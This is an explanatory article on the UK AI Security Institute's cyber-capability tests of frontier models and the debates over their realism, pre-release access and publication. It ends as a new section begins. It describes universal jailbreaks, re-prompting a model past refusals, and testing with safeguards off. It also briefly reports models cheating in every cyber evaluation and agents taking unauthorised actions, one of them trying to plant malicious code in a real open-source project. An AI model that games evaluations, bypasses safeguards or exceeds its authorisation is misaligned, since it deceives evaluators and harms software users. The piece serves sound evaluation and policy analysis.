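# How outsiders have judged the UK AI Security Institute's findings on AI hacking ability

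## What the institute tests and what it has reported

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that measures what advanced AI models can do, including how well they can break into computer systems. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. It started in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. AISI's official page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office.

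The institute is not a regulator. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), also states that it would not take responsibility for any decision to release a model or certify any model as safe. The institute tests models before release because their developers agree to it.

Outsiders rely on the institute's results largely because they have few other sources. DSIT observed in 2023 that most testing of the most advanced models happened inside the companies that built them, that only a few private organisations did any, and that nobody outside could verify what the companies reported. Independent testers now include the non-profit METR and the security firm Irregular, but someone who runs a company's network still has few sources besides the developer's announcement on what an unreleased model could do to it. The institute also has resources that most outside testers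 lack. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and access to leading models before launch, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

The institute runs two main kinds of hacking test. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag task, a security puzzle in which the setter plants a weakness in a small system and hides a string of text, the flag, behind it. For example, the search box on a made-up library's website might pass whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so that typing a database command instead of a book title can make the site print any table in the database. One table, closed to ordinary visitors, contains the flag "heron-4471". A model that returns the flag has solved the task, and a computer can mark the answer without human judgement.

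The institute sorts these tasks into four levels by the human experience each would normally require. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, breaks down a 70-task subset of the full suite of 96. The subset has 18 tasks at "technical non-expert" level (such as a data analyst with little security knowledge), 25 for apprentices with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. The harder tasks include reverse engineering, where the solver works out what a program does without its source code, and attacks on badly implemented encryption.

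A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the attacker must complete a chain of many steps to reach a goal. For example, a range might simulate a dental-supply firm with a reception laptop, a file server and a payroll database. The attacker starts on the laptop, finds a password left in a script, uses it to get into the file server, finds an administrator's credentials in an old backup there, and uses those to open the payroll database. Each step may be easy, but an attacker who misses the password never reaches the file server, and a model has to keep track of what it has found over hours of work.

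The institute's best-known range, "The Last Ones", follows this pattern on a larger scale, with 32 steps across four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Because the steps come in order, the institute can report how far a model got on average and how often it finished.

### Token budgets and safeguards

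Two choices about the set-up have a large effect on the scores. One is the token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write in a single attempt. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. A model attacking a system uses tokens for every command it tries, every result it reads and its reasoning in between, so the budget limits how long it can keep trying and how much the attempt costs.

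The institute used to find that a larger token budget made little difference, because models got stuck early and did not recover. That changed with the models of late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An attempt with the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A low cap lowers success most on long tasks, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. A score therefore means little without its token budget, and if a model is still improving when the tokens run out, its score is a lower bound.

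The other choice is how to handle safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to limit misuse of a released model. Safeguards make ability harder to measure, because a model that refuses to attack scores the same as one that does not know how. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, occasionally refused a task in the July 2026 tests, the institute's staff repeated the request until it complied. With closed models, the institute often tests a version with the safeguards switched off. It did so in December 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved a newer range called Zero Energy in all 12 runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute warned in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that such results do not reflect how the model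 performs in public deployment.

How far tests without safeguards overstate what a real attacker could get depends on how well the safeguards hold. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers its first two years of testing, its staff had found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system they had examined. The jailbroken models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of similar models with no safeguards. For requests about biological misuse, a specialist took ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. Tests without safeguards are therefore a fair guide to what a skilled and patient attacker might extract, but they overstate what an ordinary customer would get.

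### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The institute was drawn into public argument by its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to a small group of users. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens for each. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

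It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. Across all ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

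It did not complete "Cooling Tower", a second range that models an attack on an industrial control system. The institute cautioned against reading this as weakness at industrial attacks, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range and so barely faced the industrial part. (A later checkpoint of the same model, meaning a version saved further on in its development, did complete it.)

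The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone had directed it to and had already given it access to the network. The ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

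OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. According to The Decoder's news report on the institute's findings, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and failed on Cooling Tower, again in the office-network part. The institute took the result as a sign that hacking ability was emerging as a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, other developers' models should show it too, even if no one trains them for it.

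The gap between GPT-5.5's 71.4% and Mythos Preview's 68.6% is within the statistical margin of error. All four percentages fit a total of 105 attempts per model, which would be 21 expert tasks with five attempts at each. This is an inference from the figures, but if it is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. Even if every attempt were independent, chance alone would typically move a score near 70% by four or five percentage points in either direction. Attempts at the same task are not independent, since a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so the true uncertainty is wider. Mythos Preview's own score changed by more than the gap between the two models, from 73% in the first evaluation to 68.6% in the second.

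The range results don't show which model is better either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three, the same as Mythos Preview's first result. With only ten attempts per model, a difference of one run is too small to rank them. The evidence does suggest that both models were well ahead of their predecessors.

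### The time horizon

To track progress across models, the institute uses a measure called the time horizon, which it adapted from METR's work on software tasks. It assigns each capture-the-flag task a length, the time a human expert would need to complete it. Staff timed real experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, which staff estimate from how its success rate changes with task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This means it could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes, as long as they resemble the ones in the suite.

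The doubling time is the number of months it takes for the best models' horizon to double. In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time at about eight months, which it described as an upper bound. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. Over a year, an eight-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and a 4.7-month one by about 5.9, so a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the first rate and to more than an hour and a half at the second.

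Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and the institute said it could not tell whether they marked a new pace or a one-off jump. This is partly because the suite had become too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so these tasks cannot show where the model would start to fail.

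The 4.7-month figure seems fairly reliable for the models before those two. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks give a similar 4.2 months. But the figure depends heavily on the token budget. The institute later found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. For the best models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14. That estimate is partly an extrapolation, because the institute had put its longest task at 12 hours. The institute presents the doubling time as a summary of past results, not a forecast.

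Outsiders dispute whether scores on puzzles and simulated networks predict real attacks, whether the institute's brief access to models before release weakens its conclusions, and how much it should publish of what it learns.

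## Whether the test results predict real attacks

The argument over whether the institute's scores predict real attacks grew quickly after it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The institute had claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, and had left open how well it would do against better-defended ones. Commentators differed in which of these two points they mainly repeated.

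### How commentators read the Mythos results

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that the institute's evaluation backed up Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview is exceptionally effective at identifying security vulnerabilities. There is better evidence for the model's ability to build working attacks, which *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, treats as a separate skill from finding flaws. Epoch AI combined the institute's tests with other benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build attacks, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). It found the advance in discovering flaws much less clear.

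Willison also relayed Drew Breunig's argument that the model did better the more tokens the institute let it use. If that continues, Breunig reasoned, securing a system requires using more tokens to find its flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. The institute reported that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. But The Last Ones was built with a 32-step route through it, so the extra tokens took the model further along a route that was certain to exist. Extra tokens may not keep turning up new flaws in real software. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library they had already scanned with other AI tools, one low-severity flaw and four false positives.

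Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, used the same evaluation to reassure people. In *Claude Mythos, evaluated*, he judged the model "nowhere near as scary" as some of the press had claimed, but accepted that it helped attackers more than its predecessors had. This assessment is close to the institute's own. Marcus also hoped that no critical infrastructure was still small, weakly defended and open to attackers, but the institute's tests could not show whether this was true.

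Quinn was more sceptical in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, an article for the technology news site DIGIT. Quinn took the model's failure on the industrial range, Cooling Tower, as a sign that it lacked some of the skills needed in complex networks. This was a reasonable inference, since the ranges were easier than real networks, but it was soon out of date. In the next round of results, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covers, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

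An article by Marta Granados Hernández for the Center for European Policy Analysis contains the clearest overstatement. It says the institute warned that Mythos "could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure". The April evaluation contains no such warning. The institute tested the model on simulated networks, described the kind of system it could beat as weakly defended, and found that it failed on the only range that imitated industrial equipment.

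### What the ranges leave out

The sceptics rely largely on limits that the institute had itself described, some of them more than a year before Mythos. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own tests, listed the weaknesses of capture-the-flag tasks as a guide to real intrusions. Most run on Linux servers, although corporate networks also use Windows. They usually involve a few machines that can all see each other, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. They contain few false trails and hardly any monitoring, and the solver wins by finding a string rather than by extracting data or causing some effect. Much of a real intrusion is also tedious exploration, which the designers of these tasks leave out because it would bore the players.

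The institute built its ranges to fix these faults, and they fix some of them. But the model starts inside the network, whereas real attackers first have to get in, often by deceiving people. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, gives the attacks on the British companies Co-op, M&S and JLR as examples. Ghanem explained that the institute's cyber team had largely stopped running trials of AI-assisted phishing by early 2025 because it considered that danger already well evidenced. The missing break-in stage is a serious objection to the claim that the model can carry out a whole attack alone, but it is less reassuring about criminals who already know how to steal a password.

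The lack of defenders matters more. Suppose a model on the dental-supply firm's reception laptop tries a stolen password on every machine in the company. On a range, this only uses a few tokens. In a firm with a security team, hundreds of failed logins from reception at three in the morning would probably lead someone to disconnect the laptop. Models on the institute's ranges weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so their scores are no evidence that they could have avoided detection. Ghanem said in 2025 that the ability to evade monitoring was probably the first thing to check.

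There is some evidence that models' ability to evade detection has improved less than their other hacking skills. The security firm Irregular ran its own tests on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100% on network attack tasks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If this pattern holds more widely, a model's progress on undefended test networks overstates its progress against a company that monitors its network.

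The builders of a range also plant weaknesses that form a route through it, so a model that keeps trying is looking for something that exists. On a real network, an attacker may chain together several flaws and find that they lead nowhere. But a real network may also have many more ways in, since its owners did not design it as a test, so it isn't obvious how much the planted route overstates the model's ability.

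David Slater co-founded Armadin, a company that tests systems with AI attackers. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), he said current tests measure "the most bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin has a commercial interest in that view, but researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, also want tests with active defenders. They add that such tests cost far more to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are, which sceptics tend not to mention.

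### A model alone and a model with a human

All these scores are for a model working by itself. The institute's range results do not measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it. Uplift could be larger than the scores suggest. Mythos Preview's failed runs on The Last Ones still got more than halfway on average, and a skilled person might have helped a stalled run past its obstacle so the model could continue. The institute could study this through trials with human participants, which Ghanem described as the gold standard.

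RAND ran a trial in which novices and people with technical backgrounds had up to eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag tasks with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the uplift was not statistically significant and that participants almost never solved the harder tasks.

The researchers then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge. A human had to step in only when a process hung. For tasks like these, uplift and autonomy are now nearly the same, because a novice whose agent can do the whole job gains whatever the agent can do.

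Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has these abilities. That is plausible, but in the second study the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of testing novices again, and they knew what a solved task looked like. The tasks were also puzzles against passive systems, so the study has the same gaps described above. It also doesn't show how much a model helps an expert, who could already solve many of the tasks without one.

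### Whether a human would be cheaper

Bowley accepts that Mythos Preview can finish the range but argues that it was a poor way to do so. Bowley starts from the institute's methodology paper on earlier models and says that the best 100-million-token run by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80, took around 10 hours and completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token. After adding an allowance for the later steps, which are harder and should use more tokens, Bowley estimates a cost of roughly $880 a run. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, one success takes 3.3 runs on average and costs about $2,900. Bowley estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour, or $1,750 to $2,625 in total.

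The estimate of $880 looks too high. The institute gave Mythos Preview the same cap of 100 million tokens as Opus 4.6, so the harder steps could not have pushed a run past that cap. Five times $80 would put the estimate at $400. The estimate of the human cost may be too low, because the institute's post on Mythos Preview puts the human time for the range at 20 hours, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at Bowley's rates.

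The table shows how much these choices matter. The first row is Bowley's, and the others are recalculated from the published figures. The last two rows assume that the newer checkpoint had the same price and token budget.

| Assumptions | Cost per run | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowley's estimate | $880 | 3 in 10 | about $2,900 |
| Five times the Opus 4.6 run | $400 | 3 in 10 | about $1,300 |
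| Bowley's run cost, newer checkpoint | $880 | 6 in 10 | about $1,500 |
| Five times the Opus 4.6 run, newer checkpoint | $400 | 6 in 10 | about $670 |

The $400 figure assumes that the Opus run used its whole budget and that both models had a similar mix of input and output, which developers price differently. But even at $880 a run, the newer checkpoint is cheaper than Bowley's cheapest human, so the argument, already weak in April, was wrong soon afterwards.

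Bowley's point about reliability is stronger. Failing seven times in ten on a test range costs only money, because the staff can reset everything and start again. A failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders and end the attack. That would matter much more to an attacker with one particular target than to one willing to rob any of a thousand companies.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a new range that meets some of these objections. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range most fully. The institute built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British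 organisations on security, helped review the design.

The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research networks each run their own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the computers looks for malicious activity. The model starts on an attacker's machine connected to the network, but has no login. It has to recover the stored, scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research network, and it gets no other guidance.

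GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did it in all 11 runs that finished (an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth), and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At Bowley's rates, $168 pays for about an hour of a human expert's time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

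This largely answers the objection that models only find what the builders have hidden for them, but it answers the other objections less well. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, so a model could act conspicuously for 15 hours as long as the software did not block it. The institute had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that shields login secrets on a compromised machine, because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the developer's safeguards were off.

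The institute also misconfigured a router, which brought back the problem of access. The models could disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards. They still had no login, but in effect they began with a foothold, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it. Until then, Zero Energy is good evidence of how well models can move through a well-configured network, but weak evidence of whether they can get into one.

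The network was also not typical. It was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies accumulate. Thesis9 notes that a small, tidy network offers an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, which is another reason for caution. Press reports called Zero Energy hardened too, so the word evidently covers quite different levels of difficulty.

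Much of the coverage compared the five months the institute spent building the range with the five hours the model needed to beat it. Constantin, for example, put the two figures in the headline and subheading. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need the time human experts take to break into Zero Energy, which the build time doesn't indicate. The five-hour figure also comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of its median time. The five months do matter for the institute, which had expected the range to last much longer and now has to build another.

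### Evidence from real systems

Tests on real software avoid the complaint about simulations, though most of the published ones involve defenders. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes one such test, in which teams from nine public bodies met weekly for a month to search public government code for flaws using frontier models, with help from the institute and the NCSC. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. One critical flaw would have let an outsider run commands on a government service's build system by posting a specially written comment on a public page. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

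Attackers can read that code too, so the exercise is fairly direct evidence that models can find serious flaws in working systems at low cost. It is poor evidence of what a model does alone, because people checked the models' output and the best findings relied heavily on human experts to break the problem down. Some of the 407 findings were also already known and under control. The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. If that applies to attackers, a ranking of models on the institute's tests is a weak guide to which model will help them do the most damage.

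Companies with early access to Mythos Preview reported bigger gains. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was 262% above their 2025 baseline. It warned that spending on the search had also risen sharply, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

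Criminals' behaviour is the most direct check on the test results, and for months it favoured the sceptics. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software that lets AI agents run hacking tools, often with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

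The NCSC's account fits the institute's April claim about weakly defended networks fairly well. It doesn't confirm any particular model's scores, since the attackers were mostly not using the models at the top of the institute's tables. The NCSC described nothing like the Astra models' original research on Zero Energy. Those results were published only a week later and the models were new, so their absence from the autumn attacks is weak evidence that they would fail outside a simulation.

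## Whether brief access before release weakens the findings

The institute tests unreleased models only when their developers let it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) described the work as "voluntary collaboration" before and after release. The developer chooses when to hand over a model and when to launch it, and so decides how long the institute has to test it before release.

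Access can be generous in other ways. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). But developers do not tell the institute's researchers how they train the leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

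Critics who have spoken publicly about the institute's access mostly object that developers can refuse it, and say little about how brief it is. The argument against brief access relies mainly on the institute's own research into how a test's set-up changes the result.

### Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra

Constantin reports that the institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra began on 10 November 2026 and ended on 13 November, using a version that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its account of the model's abilities and safeguards, on 17 November and launched the model at about the same time. The institute published its results on 1 December.

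The model's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so about six runs could be done one after another on a single copy of the range in four full days (96 hours). Twelve would have taken about 185 hours, or nearly eight days. If all 12 took place in the window, the institute must have done some of them at the same time, presumably on separate copies of the network so that they did not interfere with each other. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so only two of its runs could have been done on one copy in four days.

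Running in parallel is affordable, since twelve runs at the median cost of $168 come to about $2,000. But it doesn't give staff more time to notice and fix mistakes. For example, the institute misconfigured a router on Zero Energy. Staff who discovered an error like that on the third day could hardly repair the range and repeat the runs by the end of the fourth.

The output also takes time to check. Zorz gives the median run as 73.1 million tokens, so 12 runs would produce almost 900 million, far more than anyone could read. Evaluators still have to examine it, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to investigate. The institute had 18 days to check the output between the end of testing and publication, but OpenAI's system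 card came out after only four.

### Few runs

A short window may leave time for only a few attempts, which makes the success rate uncertain. In April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts. Over thousands of attempts under the same conditions, it could plausibly finish anywhere from 11% to 60%. The table gives this and other results with 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to calculate uncertainty for small samples.

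| Result | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (hypothetical) | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, The Last Ones) | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview, later checkpoint, The Last Ones) | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy) | 76% to 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's result is informative despite the short window because it was so one-sided. A middling success rate takes many more attempts to estimate. Estimating a rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points would take about 80. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost, 80 attempts would take four days on about 14 copies of the range and cost about $13,000 in model use. The institute could probably afford this, though building and supervising so many copies would be harder than paying for the model use.

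Short windows aren't the only reason for small samples. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by the institute's staff, mostly tested models already on the market but still used only five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. A longer window would allow more runs, but the institute would have to choose to do them.

### Tight token budgets

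McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including the institute's capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, with much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. At large budgets, newer models generally scored higher, solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A fixed budget can therefore increasingly understate ability with each new generation. The researchers compare a low budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

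With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in the institute's capture-the-flag suite. When the institute removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

This is a real problem with the scores, but the short window is probably not the main cause. AISI says it keeps the 2.5-million-token cap to compare models over time, and because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a time horizon. The four-day window did not force a tight token budget on GPT-6.2 Astra either. At the pace of its median run, about 4.7 million tokens an hour, one attempt could have used roughly 450 million tokens in that time, well above the 100 million AISI had allowed on The Last Ones.

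McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of token budgets rather than just one. This would especially help readers of rushed tests, who could see whether a model was still improving when it ran out of tokens.

### Testing an unfinished model

The developer may also keep changing a model after handing it over. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than the first on both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

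The range results are weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better. If both checkpoints had been equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed more than a third of the time. On Cooling Tower, the later checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the first never did. Assuming the first also had ten attempts, chance would produce a gap at least that large between equally good checkpoints about a fifth of the time. The later checkpoint did better on both ranges, and the institute describes its cyber results as stronger overall, so it probably was better, but ten attempts are too few to show by how much.

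When testers get a model just before launch, the version they test is more likely to match the released one. OpenAI had only days to change GPT-6.2 Astra after the institute tested it, so the two versions are probably close. A tester who receives a model two months early can do more runs, but that version may differ more from what the public gets. Access at several stages of development, which Anthropic described in 2025, would reduce both the shortage of testing time and the mismatch between versions.

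### What early results can change

The main argument for testing before launch, even briefly, is that the developer can still act on what the testers find. According to the think tank CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before release. This is good evidence that early testing can improve safeguards, though it concerns biology rather than hacking.

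It is less clear that such work fits into a few days. The law firm Burges Salmon credits comprehensive access and sustained engagement before launch with more sophisticated discoveries and faster fixes. Some flaws turn up quickly. The New York Times reports that the institute's staff got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But the developer then needs time to repair the safeguards, and the testers to try to break them again.

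According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that after the institute's test it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. This doesn't establish that the test caused the changes. OpenAI also had its own evidence, and it rated the model "Critical", its top risk category for cybersecurity, in the system card.

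The institute can also keep testing after release. For example, it received the later Mythos Preview checkpoint after publishing its first evaluation, and revised its findings within weeks. But by then some users already have the model. Later testing isn't guaranteed either, because some developers now give their most capable models only to approved customers, and the institute cannot simply buy access to those.

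### When a model fails the test

The institute answers doubts about underestimation by saying that readers should treat its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a good answer for successes, because more time, more tokens or a later checkpoint might have made GPT-6.2 Astra look stronger but would not undo its 12 successes.

The answer no longer holds when a reader takes a failed test as reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports that the institute cautioned it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and that success rate would still be useful to a criminal who can attack hundreds of companies.

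Quinn made a version of this mistake when the first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower. The mistake would matter more if a developer made it, because developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. If the models had failed, four days of testing would have been weak grounds for a lower rating.

### When a developer refuses

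Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' report that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, extend a test or delay a launch.

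Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in its July cyber tests. Seventeen of these involved Mythos 5, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Ticong reports that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened security. The pause might partly explain the decision, but it does not easily explain why American organisations received access. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute for an embarrassing report, but a tester that relies on developers' goodwill has reason to worry about how they will react to its findings.

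Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more refusals, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

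The government replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just the week before. Later in September, though, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep new models from the institute, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. OpenAI submitted GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the fears were premature for that company at least. But all three models in the Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, and the institute has published no comparable scores for other developers' models.

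The government has been considering a legal remedy since at least November 2024, when Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that it planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. They called this step critical to the institute's "power and independence". eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the system was still voluntary in August 2026. Narayan had defended the voluntary system to Parliament on 8 July, partly on the grounds that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all giving the institute early access, but did not rule out legislation. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than two months later, which weakened that defence considerably.

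Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, raised the same weakness in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Browne objects that the institute evaluates models only "on a voluntary basis" and so cannot protect Britain from superintelligent AI. He proposes banning the development of such systems, which goes well beyond compulsory testing.

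A law that only required testing before release would not ensure that the tests were good. A developer could comply by handing over a model four days before launch, unless the law also set a minimum period. eWeek adds that lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covered only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, credentials and network access. A British law also could not override American export controls. The US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, although the institute could still test it.

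## How much the institute should publish

The institute decides how much outsiders learn about each test, however good its own access to the model. It publishes much more than it did in 2024, but mostly as summaries that readers have to take on trust.

### From unnamed models to private tests

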